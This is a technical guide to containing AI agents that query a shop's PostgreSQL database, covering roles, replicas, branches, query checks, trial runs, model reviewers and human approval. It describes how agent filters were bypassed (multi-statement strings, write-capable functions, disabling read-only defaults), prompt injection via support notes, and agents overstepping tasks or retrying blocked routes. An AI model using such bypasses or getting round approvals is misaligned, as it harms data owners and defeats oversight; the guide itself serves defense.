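The weakest safeguard is a text filter, in which the operator's code passes a query to the database only if it begins with SELECT. The database does not enforce this restriction itself, so it will run any DELETE that gets past the filter.

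With a read-only transaction, the database does the enforcing. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, such a transaction rejects INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on all but temporary tables, as well as TRUNCATE, GRANT and every CREATE, ALTER or DROP command. An operator can also make read-only transactions the default for a role:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_reports SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
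```

This default stops a mistaken DELETE, but a statement can override it, so it doesn't stop an agent that reads the error message and then switches the setting off.

A role without write rights is much firmer, because the role can't grant itself new ones.

The fourth arrangement is a read replica, a server that continuously replays the original database's log of changes. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, all connections to such a server are read-only, and no command can change this while the server remains a replica.

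| Arrangement | What enforces it | Can the agent's SQL undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | The operator's code | Yes, if a harmful query looks harmless to the filter |
| Read-only transaction | The database, until the transaction ends | Yes, if the query tool lets the agent end the transaction or change the default |
| Role without write rights | The database, for every statement | No, but a function that runs with its owner's rights may still write |
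| Read replica | The database, while it replays the original's log | No, but the server becomes writable if it replaces the original |

### Why the first word of a query is not enough

CVE-2025-59333 is a flaw in an MCP server by ExecuteAutomation. The server's `read_query` tool checked that the text began with "select", then sent all of it to the database. The OSV advisory *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333* lists versions 1.1.0 and earlier of the npm package as affected.

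The check failed partly because the PostgreSQL driver accepts several statements in one string, and the check only required the first to begin with SELECT. Forbidding multiple statements would not have been enough, because a SELECT can call functions that do more than read data. Suppose the shop's developers wrote a function `archive_notes()` that copies old support notes to a file and deletes the originals. The query `SELECT archive_notes();` passes the filter and deletes data. An agent could easily run it by mistake while exploring the database. PostgreSQL also has built-in functions that interrupt other users' sessions.

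Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, found the same check in the Simple PSQL MCP Server, a Python program. Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* notes that the program's database driver can help prevent ordinary SQL injection but doesn't help when the agent writes the whole command. The maintainer replied that the project was an educational template and that its instructions already warned of the danger. That is a fair answer for a template, but people build real tools from templates.

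Both advisories recommend restricting the database account. OSV also advises against accepting several statements at once. Node.js Security's sample code also revokes the new role's right to call built-in functions, but this has little effect because the role keeps that right through PUBLIC. Giving the agent its own role helps more. PostgreSQL lets an ordinary role end only the sessions of roles whose rights it has, so an agent that shares the website's account could disconnect the website.

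A read-only transaction can fail in a similar way. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which ran each query in a read-only transaction that it then rolled back. This blocked a simple DROP. But the driver again accepted several statements in one query string, so the string could end the transaction early and run the remaining statements with the account's full privileges.

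A researcher had reported this flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and retired the project. In August the unfixed npm package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. The software company Zed Industries published a fixed version that sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one command, and closes the session after each call. Datadog Security Labs also recommends a restricted role.

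More elaborate filters also keep failing. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) described how the restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro checked the names of functions in a query but overlooked those in the FROM clause. The same month, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reported an incomplete denylist in Amazon's PostgreSQL server for agents. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described another flaw in that server, through which planted text could lead to operating system commands on the database's host machine. AWS calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control.

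### What a replica still allows

The shop can run its reporting agent on a replica, so that a slow report doesn't compete with customers who are checking out. The operator should first send `SHOW in_hot_standby;` through the agent's query tool and check that it returns `on`, because some replicas accept writes. These include replicas that use PostgreSQL's logical replication, which transmits changed rows rather than the log itself.

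An agent that connects to a replica still needs a restricted database role. If the original server fails and the replica takes over, PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions connected and lets them write. The operator has to restrict the role on the original server, because the replica copies its roles from there and rejects GRANT and REVOKE. The PostgreSQL documentation also warns that a session on a replica can write to other databases through dblink, an extension that opens connections to them.

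A replica contains every row of the `customers` table, so it does not prevent leaks. Magebit's SELECT-only query tool for Magento online shops is off by default, and the company warns users that the tool gives an agent "bulk read access to your production database".

A replica can also return out-of-date results. Suppose an agent marks order 42 as shipped on the original and then checks the replica. The replica may still list the order as paid, leading the agent to conclude that the update failed and try again. Repeating `ship_order` would change no rows, but repeating an operation that adds a refund could pay the customer twice. The query tool can reduce this risk by attaching the time of the last replayed change to each result.

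Long queries add to the delay. If the original database removes old versions of rows that a report on the replica is still reading, the replica must either postpone the change or cancel the report. Postponing it leaves everyone else on the replica with older data. The `hot_standby_feedback` setting avoids many of these conflicts by making the original keep old row versions for longer, so a long report on the replica can take up space on the original.

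A replica is no substitute for a backup. If someone runs `DELETE FROM orders;` on the original, the replica deletes the rows too, usually within moments. A `DROP` also reaches the replica, which eventually cancels any query still using the table.

### Time-outs, row caps and masked columns

PostgreSQL can stop any statement that runs for too long, but Azure's documentation for its hosted version gives a default of 0, which means no limit. The operator can set one for the agent's role:

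```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_reports SET statement_timeout = '30s';
```

The agent can change the time-out within its own session, even if its table rights are restricted. If sessions are shared, the changed time-out can also cancel other users' queries. Accepting one command per call and opening a new session each time solves both problems, since the changed setting disappears before the next query. The operator should also limit the number of calls, because a hundred 29-second queries would each stay within the time-out but together occupy the database for 48 minutes.

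A row cap limits how much of a result the agent receives. Socket, which tracks software packages, lists a MariaDB tool whose example settings limit each query to 1,000 rows and 30 seconds. The cap keeps large results out of the model's context, but it doesn't limit how much work the database does. For example, a query that pairs every order with every support note and counts the pairs returns a single row. It also doesn't keep data private, because an agent can fetch the customer list a thousand rows at a time.

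Row caps can also cause wrong answers. In an example from *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), a user asks how many accounts are connected to a given account. The tool returns its default 100 rows and reports a total of 343. An agent that counts the rows it received will answer 100.

Suppose the agent then counts how many of the delivered rows meet a further condition. If the tool delivered r of n rows and k of them meet the condition, the true number K lies in the range

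k ≤ K ≤ k + (n − r).

With 12 matches among the 100 rows, the full count could be anything from 12 to 255. If the tool doesn't report the total, the result shows only that there are at least 12. Zhang recommends that every result include the total number of rows and indicate whether it is complete, and that a program check the agent's claims against this information. For the shop, the simplest remedy is to have the agent count in SQL, because the database then counts all the rows before the cap applies.

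To limit what the agent reads, the operator can mask columns in a view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW customers_masked WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, country, '***@' || split_part(email, '@', 2) AS email
FROM customers;
```

The agent can now count customers by email provider without seeing anyone's full address, as long as its role has no rights on `customers` itself. Replacing each address with a hash, a code computed from it, would be less safe, because anyone who knows an address can compute its hash and look for it in the table. Column masks also miss personal details in free text, such as the names and phone numbers that the shop's customers often write in `support_notes`.

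### Repairing data on a copy

Some agents have to write, and the operator can let them do so on a disposable copy. Take the five orders with negative totals that stop the nightly revenue report:

1. The operator copies `orders` to another database, saves a second copy there as `orders_before`, and gives the agent a login that works only in that database. The agent may change `orders` but not `orders_before`.
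2. The agent makes its repair.
3. A program lists every difference between the two tables.
4. A person reviews the differences.
5. The operator applies the approved changes to the live database from an account that the agent cannot use.

Two queries are enough to find the differences:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders EXCEPT SELECT * FROM orders_before;
SELECT * FROM orders_before EXCEPT SELECT * FROM orders;
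```

The first query lists new rows and the new versions of changed rows, and the second lists deleted rows and the old versions of changed rows. If the agent emptied the table, the second query would return every order in the shop, and the reviewer would see the problem at once.

A program can reject obvious failures before the review. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that repairs a failed data-processing job on a separate branch of the data. Before the branch can replace live data, a fixed program examines it and returns true or false. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025), an engineer defines this check and also reviews the result. The shop's check could require that exactly five rows differ, that only their totals have changed, and that no total is negative. Changes that turned five genuine refunds into sales would pass this check,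 so a person still has to review them.

Customers keep ordering while all this happens, so the operator cannot simply replace the live table with the repaired copy. That would erase every order placed in the meantime. It is safer to apply each approved change separately, on the condition that the old value is still there:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET total_cents = 1900
WHERE id = 17 AND total_cents = -1900;
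```

If an accountant has already corrected order 17, this statement changes no rows and the operator can investigate. The condition checks only the total, so if the repair also depends on the order's status, the WHERE clause has to include that too.

A copy of the database doesn't isolate everything the agent can affect. Zhang points out that undoing changes in a database doesn't undo changes to files, caches or outside services. A copy of the shop's database may still contain working credentials for its payment provider, and an agent that tests a refund there could send real money. The operator has to remove such credentials before the agent starts.

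### How branches save storage

Ten full copies of a 500-gigabyte database take up 5 terabytes, even if each agent changes only a few rows. A database branch is a copy that shares all unchanged data with the original and stores only the changes.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of building branches. Xata and Tiger Data copy a block of disk storage when an agent first changes something in it. Neon keeps a separate change log for each branch from the point where it diverges, and rebuilds the data from the log when needed. Dolt stores data in a tree and, after a change, rewrites only the path to the changed part. PostgreSQL 18 can create a branch-like clone on certain file systems, but nobody may be connected to the original during cloning, so a live shop would have to clone a replica's data or a restored backup instead.

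Sharing saves less space when changes are scattered, because storage systems copy whole blocks of 4 to 64 kilobytes. An agent that corrects 1,000 orders in 1,000 different blocks could add up to 64 megabytes to a branch, even if it changes only a few bytes in each. Storage use also depends on the type of change. In a software development test with schema changes, Neon used about 4 gigabytes of extra storage and Dolt used 93 megabytes, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. In a data-cleaning test, Dolt used more because it wrote a new column's default value into every row. Ang and colleagues consider Neon's figures reliable only to an order of magnitude.

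None of the tested systems completed all five of the study's workloads, some of which needed 1,000 branches. Neon's cloud service allowed about 20 active branches at once, and some of Dolt's reads became thousands of times slower than Neon's. These limits hardly affect a shop that wants one branch for one repair. Finding the differences between branches may be harder, because only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging them. With Neon, the operator would need queries like those above to find the differences.

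Agents also leave more branches to clean up. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

### Chronos: branches on top of an existing database

Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, describe a program that adds branches to existing systems, including PostgreSQL, without modifying them. It sits between the application and the database and rewrites each query. Every branch has a range of whole numbers and a read point f within it. Every stored version of a row has a range too, and a branch sees the version if

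low ≤ f < high

and the version is not marked as deleted.

Suppose order 17 has a single version, with the range from 1 up to but not including 100, written [1, 100). To create a branch for the agent, Chronos might reserve 1 for a record of the starting point, assign [2, 40) to the agent and leave [40, 100) for the live shop. The three read points are then 1, 2 and 40. All of them fall within [1, 100), so Chronos doesn't have to copy the order. When the agent corrects the total, Chronos splits the range:

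| Total in cents | Range | Visible to |
|---|---|---|
| −1,900 | [1, 2) | The record of the starting point |
| 1,900 | [2, 40) | The agent's branch |
| −1,900 | [40, 100) | The live shop |

The record of the starting point is needed for the merge. Chronos compares each changed row in three places, which shows whether the agent, the live shop or both changed it:

| Starting point | Agent's branch | Live shop | Result of the merge |
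|---|---|---|---|
| −1,900 | 1,900 | −1,900 | The agent's value goes live |
| −1,900 | −1,900 | 0 | The live value stays |
| −1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | The shared value stays |
| −1,900 | 1,900 | 0 | Someone must resolve the conflict |

Zhou and colleagues let a user, an agent or a fixed policy resolve conflicts. For live orders, a person should decide, or at least an agent other than the one that made the change. Before publishing the merge, Chronos checks whether either branch has changed since the comparison. If one has, it starts again. Otherwise, it makes all changes visible together, including those to files and search indexes.

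Comparing row by row misses some conflicts. For example, the agent might delete customer 7 from its branch because the customer has never ordered anything, while customer 7 places an order in the live shop. The two changes affect different rows, so the merge finds no conflict and leaves an order without a customer. PostgreSQL normally prevents this by enforcing the link between the tables, but Chronos cannot yet use such constraints. The operator would have to add a check for orders without customers to the review.

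Chronos also slows the database. In standard load tests, unmodified PostgreSQL handled 1.18 to 1.75 times as much work per second. Changing the schema of a shared table makes Chronos copy every row that the branch can see. All queries, including those from the shop's website, must also pass through Chronos. An agent that found a direct login to the database could bypass the branches and change live data. The CMS experiment at CERN uses Chronos to manage its agents' knowledge and test data. Chronos makes sense for agents that try out hundreds of alternatives, but a shop that repairs a few orders a month is probably better off with an ordinary copy.

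### Private data in copies

Supabase recommends branches and anonymised copies in place of production data, and the two protect against different harms. A branch of the live shop's database protects the orders from a mistaken DELETE, but it contains every customer's real address, and a prompt injection in `support_notes` works as well there as in the original. With an anonymised copy, the agent may still follow the injected text, but it has much less to leak.

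If the operator creates a branch and then masks its email addresses by replacing them with invented ones, a merge would overwrite the real addresses, because the merge rules above treat each invented address as a deliberate change. The operator should therefore mask a separate copy first and branch from that, or exclude the masked columns from the merge.

Old copies are also a risk, because a forgotten branch may still hold the data of a customer who asked the shop to erase it. Deleting the branch does not always remove the data. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt kept the history of deleted branches, whereas Neon reclaimed the space. Each copy should have an expiry date, and the operator should find out what the system keeps after a copy is deleted.

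### Choosing an arrangement

| Task | Suitable arrangement | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A replica, a role that can read only the necessary views, one statement per call, a time-out and a row cap that reports the total | Private or outdated information in permitted answers |
| Data repair | A copy of the affected tables, a list of differences, and conditional updates from another account | A wrong decision about which rows are errors |
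| Schema change | A full-size branch with masked data, tests, and a reviewed script for the live database | A script that behaves differently on the busy live system |

For a schema change, the operator should run the script on the live database rather than copy the branch's data into it. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that adds a loyalty level to each customer. It creates one branch to add the column and another to fill it in. When tests show that nearly everyone is in the lowest level, the agent returns to the first branch and tries different thresholds. The operator can then review the final script and run it once on the live data, so that it also covers customers who joined during the tests. The branch should be about as large as the live database, because a command that takes a second on a small copy may block `orders` for minutes on the live one.

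## Checking and approving queries before they run

Some agents need a permission that can do serious damage. Suppose the shop's developers placed 40 test orders from three accounts with addresses at `test.example`, and the manager wants them removed. The operator gives a maintenance agent a role that can read `customers` and delete from `orders`. The agent writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (
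  SELECT customer_id FROM customers
  WHERE email LIKE '%@test.example'
);
```

This statement deletes all one million orders if at least one test account exists, even though it looks right. The `customers` table has no column called `customer_id`; its own column is called `id`. PostgreSQL raises no error because an inner query may use columns of the outer one, so it takes `customer_id` from `orders`. The condition then compares each order's customer number with itself, which makes it true for every order.

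The operator has several ways to check the statement before it takes effect:

| Check | What it examines | Result for this DELETE | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | The text | Passes | Blocks harmless text that contains a forbidden word |
| Syntax-tree check | The structure | Depends on the rules | Someone has to write and maintain the rules |
| Estimated row count | The database's statistics | Probably stops it | Estimates can be far off |
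| Trial run with rollback | The rows that change | Stops it | The full work of the deletion, with locks |
| Second model | The statement, the request and any context supplied | May stop it | A model call per statement, and false alarms |
| Human approval | Whatever the prompt shows | Often passes if the prompt shows only SQL | Time and attention |

### Forbidding words

A denylist searches the statement's text for forbidden patterns. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, list 41 rules for one of their tests of tool-using agents, six of them for databases. One rule forbids any query that contains DROP TABLE, DROP DATABASE or TRUNCATE. Another requires, for every query q,

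Contains(q, "DELETE") ⇒ Contains(q, "WHERE"),

and there is a matching rule for UPDATE.

The DELETE rule requires the word WHERE, so it catches `DELETE FROM orders;`. It accepts the agent's statement, which contains WHERE twice. It also accepts `DELETE FROM orders WHERE true;` and `DELETE FROM orders; -- WHERE`, where the required word is only a comment. The published rules convert the names of some cloud resources to lower case before comparing them, but they don't do this for SQL, so a program that followed them literally would let `drop table orders` through.

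A rule that blocks any statement containing the word DELETE but no WHERE also blocks harmless statements. For example, if a customer writes "Please DELETE my account" and the agent saves the message in `support_notes`, the rule blocks the INSERT because the message contains DELETE and the statement has no WHERE.

The operator can add `WHERE true` and `1 = 1` to the list, but infinitely many other conditions also match every row. For example, a `DELETE` with `WHERE id = id` or `WHERE total_cents > -100000000` would also empty the table.

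Most of Soteria's rules concern the sequence of an agent's actions, such as looking up an order before changing it, so checking each statement on its own can't enforce them. The agent first writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules. A monitor then checks each call as it happens, because the agent may depart from the plan. He and colleagues recorded no violations with Soteria across 207 tasks and four models, while the alternatives they tested completed at most 93% of tasks without a violation.

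That result depended on the monitor. In airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% of runs were free of violations with verified plans alone, and 100% were with the monitor added. But these figures measure only whether the agents obeyed the written rules, and an agent can delete every order in the shop without breaking any of them. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the researchers had to correct some and add others when they audited the results.

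### Allowing known forms

A syntax-tree check parses the statement first, so comments and quoted text don't interfere with it. *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, a post on the website of the SQL-checking library HeimdaLLM, explains that such a check can identify the tables, columns, joins and functions in a query and test for required conditions. It can also edit the query, such as by adding a row limit.

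The operator can use the parsed structure to forbid bad forms or to allow only known ones. For deletions in the shop, the only permitted form might be this, with at most 50 numbers:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id IN (1041, 1042, 1057);
```

The check now rejects the agent's DELETE because it contains a subquery, and nobody has to work out what the subquery does. The agent has to find the test orders with a SELECT and list them in the DELETE, which can include at most 50 orders. If the agent makes the same mistake in the SELECT, it gets a million order numbers, too many to list in one statement. It could still send many statements.

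Forbidding bad forms is harder, because a query's text may not show whether a condition is always true. For example, `total_cents >= 0` matches every order in a shop without refunds but excludes some orders in a shop that has them. A simple rule requiring a table name before every column would at least catch the agent's mistake. The agent would have to write `customers.customer_id`, and PostgreSQL would reject the query because that column does not exist.

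An allowlist is the better choice for statements that write to the database, because an agent usually needs only a few kinds and mistakes in the list are easy to notice. If the list is too narrow, a legitimate request fails, a user reports it, and the operator adds the missing kind of statement. A gap in a denylist goes unnoticed until data has been lost. An allowlist would be a nuisance for an analyst's SELECT queries, which vary much more.

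Either way, the check depends on its parser. According to the HeimdaLLM post, SQL is complex and every database system has its own quirks, so determined attackers may find statements that the checker misreads. Postgres MCP Pro had a flaw of this kind, in which its checker overlooked functions in the FROM clause. The post still ranks syntax-tree checks among the most promising solutions, ahead of database permissions, but HeimdaLLM performs such checks and so has an interest in that ranking. A syntax tree also doesn't show what a trigger will do after the statement runs.

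### Counting the rows first

PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command takes milliseconds to show how the database would run a statement and roughly how many rows it would process, without running it. The row estimate comes from table statistics and can be badly wrong for complicated conditions, but the operator only needs to distinguish a statement that affects 40 orders from one that affects several hundred thousand.

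For an exact number, the operator's code can put the same condition into a query that only counts:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM customers
  WHERE email LIKE '%@test.example'
);
```

This query returns 1,000,000. It may have to read the whole table, but it changes nothing. Somebody has to supply the expected count, and a matching count does not prove that the rows are the right ones, since a different mistake could select 40 real orders.

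It would take less work to ask the model what its query will do. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can answer that question for MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of rows. Each of the 300 test items had a filter and a small collection, averaging about eight documents. The model had to list exactly the documents the filter matches, and a real MongoDB server supplied the correct answers.

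The items were deliberately difficult. Three of the tested models each wrote 100 items, and every item combined three or four documented pitfalls. For example, a condition that a field is greater than null matches nothing, though it seems to match every document with a value in that field.

| Model | Predicted alone | With a sheet of rules | After running the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100% |
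| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

Always answering "no documents" would have scored 14%. The models were also wrong about some filters they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 erred on 10% of its own items, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 31%. A model can therefore write a query without reliably predicting what it will match.

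An operator also cannot assume that the errors are on the safe side. When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it usually listed too many documents, which would cause a false alarm in a preview of a deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 more often listed too few, so its preview would understate the damage.

These percentages do not apply to the shop, which uses SQL and has far larger tables and mostly simpler conditions. But the `customer_id` mistake is a similar pitfall, and the remedy is again to have the database do the counting.

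In the last column of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro could run the filter and still scored only 92.1%. On 28% of the items, none of the filters it ran passed a check for having the same meaning as the original. In one case it put extra quotation marks around a field name, and the server correctly found nothing under that name. Chen and colleagues note that their check may have flagged some harmless rewrites, but the model's final answer was also wrong on about 22 of these items per run. They recommend running the original filter and returning the result unaltered. The shop's code should therefore build the counting query from the agent's DELETE instead of asking the agent to write one.

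### What a trial run can miss

In a trial run, the database carries out the deletion inside a transaction and then undoes it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE ... RETURNING id;
ROLLBACK;
```

With RETURNING, the database lists every order it deleted, so a program can compare the list with the test orders. This is much stronger evidence than an estimate, but it is incomplete.

The list covers only `orders`. If a trigger also deletes the support notes of each deleted order, PostgreSQL still reports 40 deleted rows, and the operator has to inspect `support_notes` separately. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checks can easily miss such effects. In three PostgreSQL tasks, triggers added a row, removed one or altered a value without changing the agent's SQL. A rule that checked the SQL's operation and target tables accepted all 27 of these runs, although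 it rejected all nine unapproved writes that appeared in the SQL itself.

PostgreSQL can also postpone some constraint triggers until COMMIT, so they don't fire in a trial run that ends in ROLLBACK unless the operator's code runs `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;` before inspecting the result.

Like work on a copy, a trial run can still affect outside services. If a trigger calls an email service whenever an order is deleted, the trial run could send a million cancellation notices. *Cordon* (2026) describes transactions for agents that roll back only recoverable local state and delay outside effects until the commit. The shop can do this by having the trigger write each message to a table. A separate program then sends only the committed messages, and a rollback removes the rest.

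A rollback also leaves some traces inside the database. Sequences, the counters that supply new row numbers, do not return to their earlier values, so a trigger that uses one to number its log entries will leave a gap.

A trial deletion also locks the deleted orders, so nobody else can change them until the rollback. This is harmless for 40 test orders, but a trial deletion of a million stops the warehouse from marking anything as shipped. Getting an exact count of the matching orders first is safer, and a time-out should limit the trial.

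On MySQL, a trial run can make permanent changes even if the operator plans to roll it back. MySQL commits the current transaction before it executes a command such as DROP TABLE, and a later ROLLBACK cannot restore the table. If the agent's script deletes some orders and then drops `support_notes`, both changes become permanent during the trial. Operators have to test such scripts on a copy of the database.

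Finally, the data can change between the trial and the real run. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 16 kinds of operation on PostgreSQL, such as restarting a job or granting a role. A second program changed the data between the check and the write. When the check was separate and the write that followed was unconditional, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. The experiment forced a change in every case meant to test one, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

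In these tests, putting the safety conditions in the write statement itself prevented all unsafe writes. So did having the database refuse a write when the row's version number had changed, but this also blocked 80% of the writes where the change was harmless, while the conditions in the statement blocked none of them. But those conditions protect only against hazards that someone thought to include. When Zheng and colleagues added five other hazards, all five got through.

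The version number also has to come from the operator's code. When the model copied it into its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and the check passed if the other program had since advanced the row to that number.

The operator can make sure that the database saves exactly the changes the program inspected by committing that same transaction, instead of rolling it back and running the query again. This works well when a program decides within milliseconds, but if a manager has to approve the changes, the affected rows stay locked until the manager decides.

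### Review by a second model

A second model can compare the statement with the manager's request, which none of the mechanical checks can do. If it receives the schema, it may detect that the `customers` table has no `customer_id` column. Without the schema, the DELETE looks like a sensible way to remove test orders.

The largest published comparison comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews each of the coding agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. The safety company Apollo Research then searched for attacks that would get past the classifier. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of these deliberately difficult attacks.

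Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because even without it the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models.

Other tests of using a second model to check actions are less encouraging. In a test by He and colleagues, a model judged every action against the full written policy. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the judge left the number of violations unchanged at 11. With GPT-5.4-mini on a set of mostly file and office tasks, it reduced violations from 42 to 16, but the share of tasks completed fell from 11.6% to 4.7%. Many of these violations were skipped steps, which are harder to notice than a dangerous command. The verifier in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* also performed poorly with long policies, refusing many legitimate requests.

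No reviewer can tell a harmful action from a safe one if the two look identical before they run. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of actions, one clean and one with a hidden side effect, in which the information available beforehand was the same. A reviewer must give both actions in a pair the same verdict, so whenever it approves a clean action, it also approves the harmful one. GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld 30, and no reviewer could have blocked more harmful actions while approving eight clean ones. A check of the actual changes classified all 76 actions correctly.

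### How well people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic's data suggest that human approval is often the weakest control. Users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone is weak evidence because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through a coding session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

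The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so a developer working with a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89% is very large. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

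Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code could explain some of this.

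Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to database settings without close review.

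A standing rule that the agent must ask first can also give a false sense of security. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first wrote rules for deletion, spending and other consequences, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which a participant had approved when asked. This group blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action individually. At the shop, someone would still have to judge each request under an "ask before deleting" rule, but not under "never drop a table".

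The content of an approval prompt probably matters a great deal. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. The Supabase developer whose agent ran `prisma migrate diff` would have had the same problem.

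Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. They also suggest letting users reject a whole approach, since an agent may respond to one refusal by trying another route to the same result. For the agent's DELETE, the operator's code could fill in a prompt like this from the trial run:

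```
Task:     delete the developers' test orders (about 40)
Effect:   deletes 1,000,000 of 1,000,000 orders
          and 150,000 support notes, through a trigger
Undo:     only by restoring a backup
```

A manager who can't read SQL could reject that. None of these studies tested such a prompt for databases, but users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to understand, although people also reject them for reasons unrelated to danger.

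Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible as long as reviews are rare enough for people to read each change.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose the shop's agents send 10,000 queries a month, of which five are harmful. A check catches 90% of harmful queries and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they would make a respectable detector. The expected numbers of alerts are

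real alerts: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
false alerts: 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200

so about 204 alerts arrive, and four or five of them are real. In general, if h is the share of harmful queries, c the share of those that the check catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

c × h / (c × h + f × (1 − h)).

Here, only 2.2% of alerts are real. A reviewer will see about 44 false alerts for each real one, and is likely to get into the habit of clicking "approve".

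If the alert blocks the query, the check stops an average of 4.5 of the five harmful queries, but it also blocks 200 harmless ones. If the alert instead goes to a person who does no better than Anthropic's testers, that person stops about 0.6 of those 4.5 harmful queries on average (0.136 × 4.5) and approves the rest, which then run.

A higher catch rate would hardly change the share of real alerts. Fewer false alarms would, and so would a narrower set of queries to check:

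| What the check covers | False-alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 queries | 2% | 200 | 4.5 | 2.2% |
| All 10,000 queries | 0.2% | 20 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Only the 300 that write | 2% | 6 | 4.5 | 43% |

The last row assumes that all five harmful queries are writes, so it does not apply to leaks. With about ten alerts a month, a person can examine each one properly. The easiest way to reduce alerts to that level is to give reporting agents a read-only role, so that their queries never need this kind of approval.

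### Matching the result to the approval

Even a careful approval offers little protection if the database then does something the reviewer did not approve. The agent may send a slightly different statement, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with its filters, or the same statement may have a different effect because the data has changed. The operator's code should therefore store the approved statement, send that exact text to the database, and accept each approval only once.

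Zhang and colleagues go further and compare outcomes. In their system, EffectMatch, the application writes down the permitted changes A before anything runs. The database then executes the statement in an open transaction, and write-recording triggers collect the actual changes E, including those made by other triggers. EffectMatch commits only if the record is complete and

E = A.

In one EffectMatch example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. A database trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes. If somebody blocks the vendor between the approval and the payment, the approval is no longer valid.

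EffectMatch rejected all 27 altered PostgreSQL runs that the SQL rule had accepted, and it committed all nine clean ones. When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 27 wrong results went through. In another test, when they removed the link between the approval and the change that the program had inspected, the system committed a substituted change in 20 out of 20 attempts.

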